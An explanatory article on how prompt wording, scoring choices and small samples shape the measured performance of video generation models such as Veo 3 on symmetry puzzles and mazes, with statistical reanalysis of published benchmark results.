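# How prompt wording changes the measured performance of video generation models on visual tasks

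## How video models are tested on visual tasks

A video generation model is an AI system that produces a short video from a written instruction (the text prompt), usually together with a picture (the starting image) that becomes the video's first frame. Companies build these models for making and editing video. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a typical current model, takes text, images or video and returns clips of 3 to 10 seconds.

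Researchers also test video generation models on visual tasks. They give the model a picture of a problem, such as a maze or a half-finished pattern, ask for a video that shows the solution, and check whether it is correct. The success rate is the share of videos that solve the task. It varies with the model, the task and the wording of the text prompt, and the wording sometimes makes a large difference. Veo 3, a Google model, scored from 4% to 68% on the same symmetry puzzles under ten different wordings. The way the test works can account for part of such a gap.

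### Why test a video model on puzzles

Much of this work follows *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, a September 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Wiedemer, Li and colleagues. The paper compares machine vision with language processing, where translation and question answering each needed a separate model until a few years ago. Now a single large model trained on web text can do both, and many other tasks, when asked. Machine vision still relies on specialised programs for tasks such as cutting out or detecting objects. Video models, like language models, are large generative models trained on web-scale data, so machine vision might change in the same way. Because a video unfolds in steps, a video model could also work through a problem frame by frame, roughly as a language model writes out its intermediate reasoning.

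"Zero-shot" in the title means that the model gets only the instruction and no training for the task. Wiedemer and colleagues describe a wide range of tasks that Veo 3 solved as zero-shot, except for removing noise from a picture, which is the classic training exercise for models of this type. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They make no assumption about what the training data contained, and they built some of their tasks from scratch for that reason.

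The 2025 paper has two parts. In the first, the researchers tested Veo 3 on 62 varied tasks, from removing noise in a photograph to rolling a burrito. They made 12 videos for each task and judged all 744 themselves. In the second, they measured seven tasks more carefully: finding edges, colouring in separate objects, extracting animals from a scene, editing images, solving mazes, completing symmetric patterns and completing visual analogies. They used 25 to 54 starting images per test set, mostly with ten attempts at each, and usually ran the older Veo 2 for comparison. The second part produced 17,640 videos, 8,000 of them of mazes, bringing the paper's total to 18,384.

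The main claim in the 2025 abstract of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* is that video models are on a path to becoming general-purpose vision models. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version softens this to "may be" on that path.

### One test from start to finish

In the symmetry task, the starting image shows a grid of 10 by 16 cells with a coloured pattern on the left half and nothing on the right. The researchers send this image to Veo 3 through Google's cloud service, with a text prompt in which they instruct the model to reflect the pattern along the central vertical axis, leave the existing colours alone and keep the camera still. A language model may rewrite the prompt before the video model receives it. Veo 3 returns an 8-second video at 24 frames per second, or 192 frames.

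A program then takes one of those frames, averages the colour inside each of the 160 cells and compares the result with the correct grid. A cell counts as wrong if its colour differs by more than 15 units in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. A video fails if any cell is wrong, so one with 159 correct cells lowers the success rate as much as one in which nothing happened. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore also report the average number of wrong cells.

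Mazes need a different check, because a red circle that ends on the green goal may have passed through a wall to get there. The program tracks the circle from frame to frame and fails the video if the circle jumps over a wall or clips a boundary, or if the goal moves.

Many other tasks have no grid to compare or path to trace. For these, researchers often use a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, to judge the videos. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of 27 tasks with the same input format, uses a judge to rate progress towards the goal and adherence to the rules along the way, then multiplies the two ratings. This prevents a nearly motionless video, which breaks no rules but makes little progress, from scoring well. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) also scores the two separately, checking the rules over the whole video and the goal in the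 last frame.

These automatic judges make mistakes. He and colleagues compared their judge's choices with human preferences between pairs of videos. Agreement was 73.2% when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge but only 47.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5, close to the 50% expected by chance. A modest difference between two prompts could therefore come from the judge, particularly if one prompt produces videos that are easier to judge.

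### Which models lead now

Veo 3 is no longer among the leading models. On 1 December 2026, it ranked 33rd of 51 for turning images into video on Arena (2026), a website that ranks models by users' votes, and its version with sound ranked 23rd. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first, followed by Kling 4.0, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5. The voters do not know which model made which video, and their votes reflect taste rather than tested ability, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

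Tests on visual tasks give different results, though they come out later than the models. In August 2026, He and colleagues ranked Seedance 2.0 first with a score of 51.0, ahead of MiniMax H3 (44.4), Kling 3.0 (44.0) and Veo 3.1 (32.0). These scores are averages of the multiplied ratings, so 51.0 does not mean that Seedance solved half the tasks. *ViDecide* (2026) reports success rates between 0% and 20% for the newer Seedance 2.5 on sets of harder puzzles, even with marking that forgave small errors.

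### Counting attempts and choosing frames

Researchers can give a model one or several attempts at each task image. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt. *TiViBench* (2025) defines pass@k as the share of task images for which at least one of k videos is correct.

The two can lie very far apart. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 20%, independently of the rest. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so

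pass@10 = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The calculation also assumes that every picture is equally hard. If the model always solves a fifth of the pictures and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@10 are both 20%. With independent attempts, a pass@1 of 20% is compatible with any pass@10 from 20% to 89%, depending on how difficulty varies across the pictures.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate of random guessing. In the animal-counting test of Wiedemer and colleagues, the right answer is a number from one to nine. A single random guess is right 11% of the time, but ten guesses include the right number 69% of the time, so Veo 3's best pass@10 of 93% should be compared with 69%. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a more extreme case, in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three buckets. Ten random guesses include the right bucket 98.3%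 of the time. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro reached 99% pass@10 on the original sketches, but its pass@1 was only 45%.

Someone has to know the answer to pick the good video out of the ten, so Hochlehnert and colleagues label this kind of selection an upper bound. A user without the answer could take a majority vote instead, but the gain is much smaller. On the bucket test, voting over 20 videos raised Veo 3.1's score from 41.3% to 50.0%.

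A similar choice is which frame of each video to score. Best-frame scoring uses the most correct frame anywhere in the video, while last-frame scoring uses the final one. Wiedemer and colleagues report both where they can, because Veo tends to keep animating a scene after it has finished the task. For example, a pattern may be perfectly symmetric in the third second and spoiled by the eighth. The best frame shows what the model reached at some point, but picking it out requires knowing the correct answer. The last frame can be scored without searching for the best one, but it may understate what the model can do. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) avoids the choice by using only tasks whose answer can be shown in the last frame.

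A score can combine several generous options. For example, a best-frame pass@10 score for Veo 3 is based on the best of 1,920 frames across ten attempts. The scores for the ten symmetry wordings also use the best frame, but from only one attempt per picture.

### How little twelve videos settle

Several of the 62 tasks in the first part of the 2025 paper, including colourising a photograph and popping numbered bubbles in order, have a success rate of 0.08, or one video in twelve. That result is reasonably consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%, which is the exact binomial 95% confidence interval. If the long-run rate were 38%, twelve videos would include at most one success less than 3% of the time, and if it were 0.2%, they would include any success at all less than 3% of the time.

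| Successes in 12 videos | Reported rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% to 26% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.2% to 38% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 21% to 79% |
| 12 | 1.00 | 74% to 100% |

Comparing two prompts on twelve videos each is even harder. Even a sixfold difference, with 1 success for one prompt and 6 for the other, gives a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. This means that two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. The test also covers only the random variation between videos made from a single picture, and results might be quite different for another maze or photograph.

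Wiedemer and colleagues call the twelve-video success rates rough estimates. They also take any rate above zero as a sign that the model can solve the task. That is reasonable when success by chance is very unlikely, as with colourising a photograph, but not for a question with three possible answers, since twelve random guesses nearly always include a right one.

Test samples are small because generating videos is expensive. Geirhos et al. estimate that one Veo 3.1 video costs $3.20, or $3,200 for a thousand. He et al. ran only half of their task instances to save money. For the same reason, the Seedance 2.5 results in *ViDecide* are based on only 20 to 30 puzzles per set. In a set of 20, one solved puzzle is a score of 5%.

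### Five changes that pass for "wording"

If the sample is large enough and one prompt really does beat another, the meaning of the result depends on what changed between them. People tend to use "wording" for any edit to a prompt, which includes at least five different kinds of change. The examples below use a maze in which a red circle has to reach a green one.

- A paraphrase rewords the prompt and leaves the task, its constraints and the form of the answer as they were. "The red circle slides to the green circle" becomes "the red circle glides over to the green one". Only here does a change in the score measure sensitivity to wording in the strict sense.
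- An added constraint states what must hold or must not change: the circle never enters the black areas, the camera stays still. If the first prompt never mentioned that black means wall, the second one sets a clearer task, and part of any improvement belongs to that.
- A different answer event changes what happens in the video to show the answer. The correct path lights up, for instance, and no circle moves. Geirhos and colleagues had a language model propose new text prompts that kept the structure of each task. Where the original asked for two blue balls to glow, one proposal had them shatter. The model still has to find the same two balls, but it has to draw something else.
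- Added information about the solution does part of the work for the model, as when the prompt lists the turns to take. He and colleagues call the extreme case an oracle prompt, one that describes the intended solution as explicitly as possible. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for physical events, has a milder version: each prompt states the expected outcome, because a prompt that leaves it open allows several endings and makes the scoring hard to reproduce. The reason is a good one. But the model then only has to show the outcome, where before it had to predict it.
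- A changed starting image can leave every word in place. The maze's black lines become hedges seen from above. Geirhos and colleagues turned the sketched ball and ramps of the bucket test into a billiard ball and wooden shelves, while He and colleagues went the other way and made line drawings out of realistic scenes.

These categories sometimes overlap. "Keep the camera still" is formally a constraint, though most people would assume it in a maze task. A request for the path to light up can also reveal part of the solution if it includes where the path begins. Researchers looking for a prompt that works seldom change one thing at a time. Some of the ten symmetry wordings differ in both their constraints and the event they ask for, so a gap between their scores could come from either difference or both.

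## Ten wordings of one symmetry task

The ten symmetry wordings come from an appendix of advice on writing prompts for Veo 3, in a 2025 paper by Wiedemer and colleagues. They used the same 50 starting images throughout and changed only the text. In 25 of the images, the finished pattern is a recognisable shape, such as the letter A, a triangle, a balloon or a wineglass. In the other 25, the coloured cells are random, so a viewer cannot guess the missing half by recognising an object.

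The success rates are best-frame pass@1, and a video fails if even one cell is wrong. The table shows shortened prompts. "Wrong cells" is the average over all videos, including those that passed.

| No. | Prompt (shortened) | Shapes: success rate | Random: success rate | Shapes: wrong cells | Random: wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instantly reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis; leave the existing pattern as it is | 48% | 68% | 4.16 | 7.00 |
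| 2 | Prompt 1, plus: static camera, no zoom or pan | 42% | 65% | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 3 | Prompt 2, plus: the result must be mirror-symmetrical along the vertical axis | 36% | 52% | 6.28 | 9.04 |
| 4 | Cells in the right half fill in one by one; mirror-symmetrical along the central vertical line; static shot | 32% | 12% | 10.76 | 14.08 |
| 5 | Reflect this pattern in the central vertical axis, with no further instruction | 28% | 40% | 9.76 | 4.52 |
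| 6 | Animation of the left half being mirrored onto the right to make a symmetrical pattern; static shot | 24% | 12% | 10.96 | 16.32 |
| 7 | You're a master symmetry solver; fill the cells on the right to mirror the left, symmetrical along the vertical axis | 24% | 8% | 9.20 | 17.72 |
| 8 | Fill in the right-hand cells to complete the pattern; final image symmetrical along the central vertical line; static shot | 13% | 9% | 10.30 | 14.74 |
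| 9 | Static, smooth, realistic animation that completes the pattern by filling the right-hand side; change nothing else; no zoom or pan | 12% | 4% | 14.88 | 21.00 |
| 10 | Timelapse of a professional pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern on a white canvas; static shot | 8% | 20% | 14.20 | 12.64 |

Across the ten prompts, the success rate ranges from 8% to 48% on shapes and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. Prompt 1 has the highest rate on both. Prompt 10 has the lowest rate on shapes and prompt 9 has the lowest on random patterns, but the two differ by only a few videos. On shapes, prompt 10 led to two successful videos and prompt 9 to three. On random patterns, prompt 10 led to five and prompt 9 to one.

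Differences this large can change whether Veo 3 outscores another model. Wiedemer and colleagues also gave the task to Google's Nano Banana, which scored 37% on shapes and 28% on random patterns. On shapes, Veo 3 scores higher than Nano Banana with prompts 1 and 2 and lower with the other eight. On random patterns, it scores higher with prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5 and lower with the other six.

### How much of the spread is noise

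Ten equally good prompts would not get ten equal scores. Suppose every video of a shape had the same chance of success, 26.7%, which is the average of the ten rates. A success rate measured on 25 videos would then have a standard deviation of

√(0.267 × 0.733 / 25) ≈ 8.8 percentage points.

If the wording had no effect and the rates roughly followed a normal curve, the highest and lowest of ten rates would be 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, or about 27 points. The observed gap between the best and worst prompts is 40 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 5% of the time. For random patterns, the average rate is 29% and the expected gap is 28 points. The observed gap is 64 points, far wider than chance would produce.

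A chi-square test uses all ten scores instead of only the two extremes. It measures how far the rates lie from their average, relative to the scatter that chance would cause:

χ² = Σ 25 (pᵢ − p̄)² / [p̄ (1 − p̄)]

Here pᵢ is the success rate of one prompt and p̄ is the average of all ten. The result is 20.1 for shapes and 67.9 for random patterns, each on 9 degrees of freedom (the number of prompts minus one). If all ten prompts were equally good, a value of 20.1 or more would occur about 1.7% of the time, and a value of 67.9 or more would occur less than once in a billion times. The wording, which here includes any edit to the prompt, therefore made a real difference on random patterns. It very likely did on shapes too, though that evidence is much weaker.

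The formula treats all 250 videos in a set as independent, but the same 25 pictures appear under every prompt. This makes the test somewhat too cautious. Since no prompt gets easier pictures than another, the scores should vary less by chance than the formula assumes. A more exact test, such as Cochran's Q, would need the result for each picture under each prompt, and the table gives only totals. Neither test accounts for the choice of pictures, and another 25 shapes might favour other prompts.

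The scores of single prompts are imprecise. On random patterns, prompt 1 succeeded in 17 of 25 videos (68%), with an exact 95% confidence interval of 47% to 85%. Prompt 9 succeeded in one (4%), with an interval of 0.1% to 20%. These intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the two prompts is real, but the true gap could be well below the measured 64 points, especially since the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high.

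### Four scores that do not fit 25 videos

With 25 videos, every success rate is a multiple of 4%. The rates for prompt 2 (42% and 65%) and prompt 8 (13% and 9%) are not, so they cannot come from 25 videos each.

A few missing videos would explain all four percentages. Ten successes in 24 videos is 42%, 15 in 23 is 65%, 3 in 23 is 13% and 2 in 23 is 9%. The average numbers of wrong cells also fit a total of 23 videos. After rounding, 81/23 is 3.52, 237/23 is 10.30 and 339/23 is 14.74. Only about a quarter of numbers with two decimals can come from dividing a whole number by 23, so three matches would be unlikely by chance.

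Another possible explanation is that the table includes the average from the larger sample in the main symmetry test, where Wiedemer and colleagues made ten videos per picture with prompt 2. But an average over those 250 videos could match nearly any rounded figure, so the match is weak evidence, and this explanation would not account for prompt 8.

If one or two videos are missing from each of these four sets, the chi-square values become 19.6 and 66.8, and the conclusions stay the same.

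### Adding one sentence at a time

Most of the ten prompts differ from each other in several ways, but prompts 5, 1, 2 and 3 are easier to compare because each adds a little to the one before.

| Change | What it adds | Shapes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 5 to prompt 1 | "Instantly", and an order to keep the existing pattern | 28% to 48% | 40% to 68% |
| Prompt 1 to prompt 2 | Camera control | 48% to 42% | 68% to 65% |
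| Prompt 2 to prompt 3 | The goal, stated again | 42% to 36% | 65% to 52% |

Only the step from prompt 5 to prompt 1 raises the score, with five more shapes and seven more random patterns solved. Neither gain alone is clearly more than noise (Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.24 and 0.09). With both kinds of pattern combined, prompt 1 succeeds in 29 of 50 videos and prompt 5 in 17 of 50, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03. That is moderate evidence for one comparison among many possible ones.

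The step also changes two things at once. It adds "instantly", which sets the speed. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend asking for instant changes in tasks that turn one picture into another, because this can help avoid visual errors. The other addition is an order to leave the left half of the grid alone. A video fails if Veo 3 completes the right half perfectly but recolours one cell on the left, so this order could raise the score without improving the mirroring. Counting the wrong cells on each side separately would show whether this happened, but the published averages cover the whole grid.

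On random patterns, prompt 1 solves more puzzles than prompt 5 but leaves more wrong cells on average, 7.00 against 4.52. Passing videos have no wrong cells, so all the errors come from the failures. Prompt 1 has 8 failures, averaging about 22 wrong cells, while prompt 5 has 15, averaging about 7.5. The videos from prompt 5 often come close without passing. With only 8 failures, though, a couple of very bad videos could account for prompt 1's high average.

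The camera control sentence added in prompt 2 makes no visible difference to the success rate. The drops of 6 and 3 points amount to only about one or two videos each. The sentence may still help, because best-frame scoring finds the correct frame even if the camera drifts afterwards, and so hides much of the benefit that a fixed camera might bring. Later frames often spoil the answer even with the camera sentence in the prompt. In the main test, which used the wording of prompt 2, Veo 3 solved 88% of shapes and 100% of random patterns in at least one of ten attempts when scored on the best frame, but 44% and 72% when scored on the last frame. Comparing prompts 1 and 2 on the last frame would be a fairer test of camera control.

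Prompt 3 repeats the requirement that the result be symmetrical. Both scores fall, by 6 and 13 points, but neither fall is distinguishable from noise. These results provide no evidence that stating the goal twice helps.

### Reflecting the pattern or filling in the cells

The prompts in the table divide most clearly by whether they include the instruction to "reflect this pattern". The four that do (1, 2, 3 and 5) average 39% on shapes and 56% on random patterns, while the other six average 19% and 11%.

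This grouping comes from looking at the finished table, where some pattern will nearly always appear, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. As a rough guide, only one of the 210 ways to choose four prompts out of ten picks out the four highest scores on random patterns, and the "reflect" prompts are exactly those four. On shapes they come first, second, third and fifth, because prompt 4 scores slightly higher than prompt 5. This pattern is still unlikely to be an accident, although prompts 1, 2 and 3 share most of their text and so provide less evidence than three independent wordings would.

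Nearly all of the variation beyond chance is between the two groups. The remaining differences within the groups give chi-square values of about 9 on 8 degrees of freedom, both for shapes and for random patterns, as expected if the prompts within each group were equally good. The data therefore support a difference between the groups but not a ranking within either, and they give almost no basis for choosing between prompts 1 and 2, or between prompts 6 and 7.

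It is harder to establish why the "reflect" prompts do better, because they have several things in common. They name a single operation on the whole pattern. None of them mentions a grid, cells or a right-hand side to fill, or asks for an animation, a timelapse or an artist at work. Three of them ask for an instant change, and prompt 5, which does not, has the lowest scores of the four on both sets. Asking for a mirror image is clearly not enough by itself, since prompts 6 and 7 also do so, with different wording, and score 12% and 8% on random patterns.

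Prompts 5, 7 and 8 all describe the same finished picture, but prompt 5 asks Veo 3 to reflect the pattern, while prompts 7 and 8 ask it to fill the cells on the right so that the grid becomes symmetrical. On random patterns, prompt 5 succeeds in 10 of 25 videos and the two "fill" prompts together succeed in 4 of about 48 (p ≈ 0.003). On shapes the difference is small, at 28% against 19%. Of the comparisons in the table, this is probably the closest to a test of paraphrase that shows a large effect, though it too was chosen after the results were known. The prompts are not pure paraphrases, because prompt 7 also assigns a role and prompt 8 adds camera control.

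The wordings may also differ in what the video has to show. A person told to "reflect the pattern" or "fill in the cells" would produce the same drawing, but a video model has to produce the steps as well as the result, and filling suggests a gradual process in which each cell is a chance for an error. Prompt 4 explicitly describes cells filling in one by one, and it reaches 12% on random patterns. This explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by changing only the verb in a sentence, or by asking for the same reflection at once and step by step.

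The wording also affects which pictures are harder for Veo 3. It scores higher on random patterns than on shapes under all four "reflect" prompts, but lower under five of the other six, with prompt 10 the exception. A researcher who used only prompt 7 would see scores of 24% on shapes and 8% on random patterns, and might conclude that Veo 3 relies on recognising the object. With only prompt 1, the scores would be 48% on shapes and 68% on random patterns, and the researcher might conclude the opposite. The reversal between the two groups of prompts is too large to attribute to noise (p-value about 0.002), although this comparison was also chosen after seeing the scores.

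This may be because a familiar shape helps Veo 3 when the prompt asks it to complete something. Half a wineglass suggests the other half even if the instruction is unclear. The same familiarity could make an exact reflection harder, if Veo 3 draws a typical wineglass instead of mirroring the cells on the left. Wiedemer and colleagues do not test either idea, and the shapes and random patterns may differ in other ways, such as the number of coloured cells.

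### When the goal is unclear

Wiedemer and colleagues' first piece of advice, based on this study and their other experiments, is to remove ambiguity. They recommend writing "symmetrical along the central, vertical axis" instead of just "symmetrical".

The difference matters because a grid can be symmetrical in more than one way. If the left half is coloured and the right half is empty, filling the right half with a mirror image of the left makes the whole grid symmetrical. Filling it with a copy of the left half turned by 180 degrees also does, giving the grid the same kind of symmetry as the letter S. The scoring program accepts only the mirror image. The two answers differ for most random patterns, so a model that produced the rotated copy would usually fail, even though its output matched a prompt asking for a "symmetrical pattern".

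Prompt 10 has this problem. It asks for an artist drawing a symmetrical pattern but does not specify an axis or say that the pattern should use the half already on the grid. Prompt 9 never mentions symmetry and only asks Veo 3 to complete the pattern by filling the right-hand side. For a random pattern, almost any filling could count as completing it, so the single success out of 25 is weak evidence about whether Veo 3 can mirror a pattern.

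However, the scores only partly support the advice. No two prompts in the table differ solely in whether they name the axis. Of the six prompts that do not say "reflect", prompts 4, 7 and 8 name the axis, and prompts 9 and 10 give no direction for the symmetry. Prompt 6 fits neither group because it does not name the axis, but "the left half mirrored onto the right" is clear enough. On shapes, the three prompts that name the axis average 23% and the two vague ones 10%, but with so few videos the difference could be chance. On random patterns, the averages are 10% and 12%, even though a clear instruction should matter most there because the picture offers the least help.

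A clear goal was evidently not enough to get a good score from Veo 3. Prompts 7 and 8 both describe the right answer well, yet with either one the model fails more than nine times in ten on random patterns. Naming the axis is still sensible because it ensures that the prompt and the scoring program agree on what counts as correct, and a failure can't be interpreted without that agreement.

### The same task on newer models

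Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten-prompt comparison on a newer model. Geirhos and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tested many text prompts on Veo 3.1 but did not include a symmetry task. It is therefore unknown whether Veo 3.1, or any other current leading model, still does so much better when the prompt says "reflect".

The symmetry task in *V-ReasonBench* is the closest thing to a repeat. It uses the wording of prompt 2 and also colours cells at random, but it covers more kinds of symmetry: mirror images across a vertical, horizontal or diagonal axis, and half-turns. The grids are 10 by 16, except for the diagonal puzzles, which are 8 by 8. The scores are pass@5 on the last frame, and every cell must again be right.

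Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 each solved 26.7% of the puzzles, or 8 out of 30. Hailuo-02 solved 10%, Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro and Vidu Q2 each solved 3.3%, and Seedance 1.0 Lite solved none. On a puzzle with a horizontal axis, Seedance added decorative patterns, and the researchers noticed similar additions in other tasks with plain backgrounds.

Veo 3.1 scored lower than the 72% that Veo 3 reached on random patterns by the last frame, but the tests differed too much for this to show a decline. Veo 3 had ten attempts per picture instead of five and only had to mirror patterns from left to right. The videos in *V-ReasonBench* are also shorter, at about five seconds.

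The wording may also have lowered the models' scores. For half-turns, the prompt keeps the verb "reflect" and asks for a reflection of "180° along the central, vertical axis". Naming that axis makes the request ambiguous, and many readers would take it to mean an ordinary mirror image, which the scoring program marks as wrong. A breakdown by type of symmetry would show how much this matters, but the published score combines all types.

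*V-ReasonBench* gave all six models the same prompts to reduce bias from the wording. No model did better because it received a better prompt, but the shared wording may still suit some models more than others. Prompt 2 was written for Veo 3, and Hailuo-02 might do better with an instruction to fill in the cells.

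## Mazes and the rules a prompt must state

The symmetry scores depend on one frame of each video, so only the finished picture has to be right. In a maze, the route also matters, so the prompt needs more rules than a symmetry prompt does. Those rules do not always match the ones researchers use for scoring.

### Two maze tests of Veo 3

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on mazes twice, with very different prompts. In the first test, the starting image shows a maze with a grey mouse and a piece of yellow cheese. The prompt is one 24-word sentence in which the mouse walks around until it finds the cheese. Its only rule forbids crossing any black boundary. Veo 3 succeeded in 2 of 12 videos.

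In the second test, a red circle has to reach a green one. The prompt is about 150 words long and lists rules for the maze, the scene and the camera, repeating some of them. The researchers used 50 mazes of each size and made ten videos per maze. On 5 by 5 grids, 78% of mazes were solved in at least one of the ten videos (pass@10) with Veo 3, compared with 14% with Veo 2.

The jump from 17% to 78% looks like a large benefit from listing the rules, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is a pass@1 for a single picture, and the second is a pass@10 over 50 mazes. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a pass@10 of 78% would mean a single-attempt rate of

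p = 1 − (1 − 0.78)^(1/10) ≈ 14%,

which is slightly below the mouse's 17%. If some mazes were harder than others, the rate could be anything up to 78%. The mouse result is also imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 2% to 48%. The long prompt may be much better than the short one or no better at all.

The pictures also differ, and the researchers judged the mouse videos by eye but the circle videos with a program. The prompts describe different behaviour too. A mouse that walks around until it finds something may explore a few dead ends, whereas the circle is supposed to slide smoothly along the path.

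Veo 3 and Veo 2 were tested with the same mazes, prompt and scoring, so the comparison between them does not have these problems. The comparison between Veo 3 and Google's image generator Nano Banana is less even, because Nano Banana's prompt was one sentence asking for the correct path in blue, with no explicit rule about walls, and its scoring allowed small gaps in the line. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes and failed on all the irregular ones.

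### Reaching the goal and still failing

There are several ways for a video to end with the agent (the mouse or circle that has to move) at the goal without solving the maze. The table compares the rules in the two prompts with the checks Wiedemer and colleagues list for their scoring program.

| What goes wrong | Mouse prompt | Circle prompt | Program for the circle mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses a wall | Explicit rule | Explicit rule, given twice | Checked |
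| The walls change | No rule | Explicit rule | Not listed |
| The goal moves | No rule | Implied by "no change in scene composition" | Checked |
| A second agent appears | No rule | Implied by the same phrase | Not listed |
| The camera moves | No rule | Explicit rule | Not listed |
| The agent continues past the goal | No rule | Explicit rule: it stops on the goal | Not listed |

The listed checks are examples, so the program may catch errors that the table doesn't include. If a wall vanishes and the circle goes through the gap, a comparison with the original maze would still show that it crossed a wall. The program might register a second red circle near the goal as a jump.

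The clearest mismatch is that the program checks whether the goal moves, but neither prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep it still. Video models often move the goal, even though most people would assume it stays where it is, so a sentence about the goal might help more than a second sentence about walls.

### One template, with mistakes

Other studies have reused the long prompt. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VR-Bench, a benchmark with five types of maze, and used the prompt almost word for word for its regular mazes, changing only the colours and the shape of the goal. *Thinking in Frames* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the red circle with a "custom character" and kept nearly everything else. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) also used the prompt for some of its tests. Because so many maze results come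 from versions of one prompt, comparing these studies reveals little about how much the wording matters.

Some of the adapted prompts contain errors. In the irregular mazes of VR-Bench, a green circle has to reach a red one, but one rule bars the red circle, instead of the green one, from the black areas. The correct rule also appears elsewhere in the prompt. In the 3D mazes, a yellow ball starts on a blue cube and must finish on a red one, but a rule bars it from touching the blue cube or any area that isn't grey, so no video could follow the prompt literally. Wan and colleagues report no results for corrected prompts, so the effect of these errors is unknown.

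A more important problem is that the prompts leave out a scoring condition. VR-Bench's exact match measure requires the agent to follow the shortest route, and a single wrong step counts as failure. None of the prompts for video models asks for the shortest route, but the prompts for vision-language models, which answer with a list of moves, ask for it in four of the five maze types.

VR-Bench also measures whether the agent ends at the goal, regardless of how it got there. Two further measures cover the rules: the average share of the background that stays unchanged, and a score from 0 to 5 in which a vision-language model judges five kinds of rule-breaking. These are the results for regular mazes:

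| Model | Ends at the goal | Follows the shortest route | Background unchanged | Rule score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0% | 1.4% | 96.5% | 3.9 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 75.0% | 0% | 87.7% | 3.0 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.1% | 0% | 92.4% | 3.5 |
| Wan 2.5 | 58.3% | 0% | 69.2% | 1.2 |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 0% | 80.5% | 2.5 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 40.3% | 0% | 43.2% | 0.8 |

Sora 2 reached the goal in three quarters of its videos, but its route matched the shortest one in only 1.4%, probably a single video out of 72. When it reached the goal, its route was on average about four times as long as necessary. The language model GPT-5 reached the goal about as often (69.4%) but matched the shortest route much more often (13.9%). GPT-5's prompt asked for the shortest route, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 also answers in whole moves that a simulator carries out, so its path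 cannot drift or wobble as a circle in a video can.

Exact match may be too strict even when the prompt asks for the shortest route. Newman and colleagues point out that many mazes have more than one valid solution and that small tracking errors can cause a correct video to be marked wrong. They accept any route that reaches the goal without breaking the rules. They ignore what the agent does after first reaching the goal, because video models keep producing motion until the clip ends. A video can therefore count as a success even if it breaks the rule about stopping on the goal.

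### Rules that models break anyway

Adding a rule to the prompt makes the task clearer, but the model may not follow the rule. VR-Bench gave every video model a rule against changing the maze, but on average more than half of the background changed in the videos from Veo 3.1 Fast.

Newman and colleagues mostly used Frozen Lake, a grid puzzle in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on frozen lakes. Their prompt includes rules against entering the lake, changing the layout and adding lakes or characters. Even so, when the route was long, the open model Wan 2.2 sometimes moved the gift next to the elf. In other videos, a second elf appeared near the gift and reached it while the first was still far away.

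They also built a few small mazes to study these failures. The success rates below are for single attempts by Wan 2.2.

| Type of maze | Moves needed | Success rate | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1–2 | 60% | Gift moves, or elf takes a wrong path |
| Mostly lake, with one narrow corridor | 3–7 | 69% | Elf enters the lake |
| Gift next to the elf, but behind a lake | 4–5 | 6% | Elf enters the lake |
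| Gift nearby, but only a long way round (4 by 4 grid) | 8 | 29% | Gift moves |
| The same on a 6 by 6 grid | 12 | 0% | Gift moves |

Wan 2.2 can avoid lakes, since it succeeded in 69% of attempts when lakes covered most of the grid. It usually failed when the gift was close and a lake blocked the direct path. The prompt stated the same rule in both cases, so an unclear rule is unlikely to explain the failures. Newman and colleagues attribute them to a bias towards reaching the goal, even if that means breaking the rules. There were at most a handful of mazes of each type, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

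Whether a video follows the rules also depends on the model. With the same prompt on 4 by 4 grids, broken rules accounted for 32.5% of Wan 2.2's failures and 77.5% of HunyuanVideo 1.5's. The HunyuanVideo version tested generates a video in 8 steps instead of 40, which may have made it worse at keeping the scene intact.

Some failures occur because the video is too short for the route. In clips of about five seconds, Wan 2.2 reliably solved routes of up to 9 steps but succeeded less than 10% of the time at 13 steps or more. Newman and colleagues started a new clip from the last good frame of the previous one, and combined this with a method for picking promising attempts. Success on routes of 10 to 13 steps rose from 7% to 67%. Li and colleagues also improved results on long routes by raising the number of frames from 81 to 121.

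The end of the Frozen Lake prompt may make this worse. It requires the video to end with the elf touching the gift, and if the route does not fit into the clip, the model can show that ending only by breaking another rule. A prompt for a video in which the elf follows the route as far as time allows might lead to fewer moving gifts, but none of these studies tested one.

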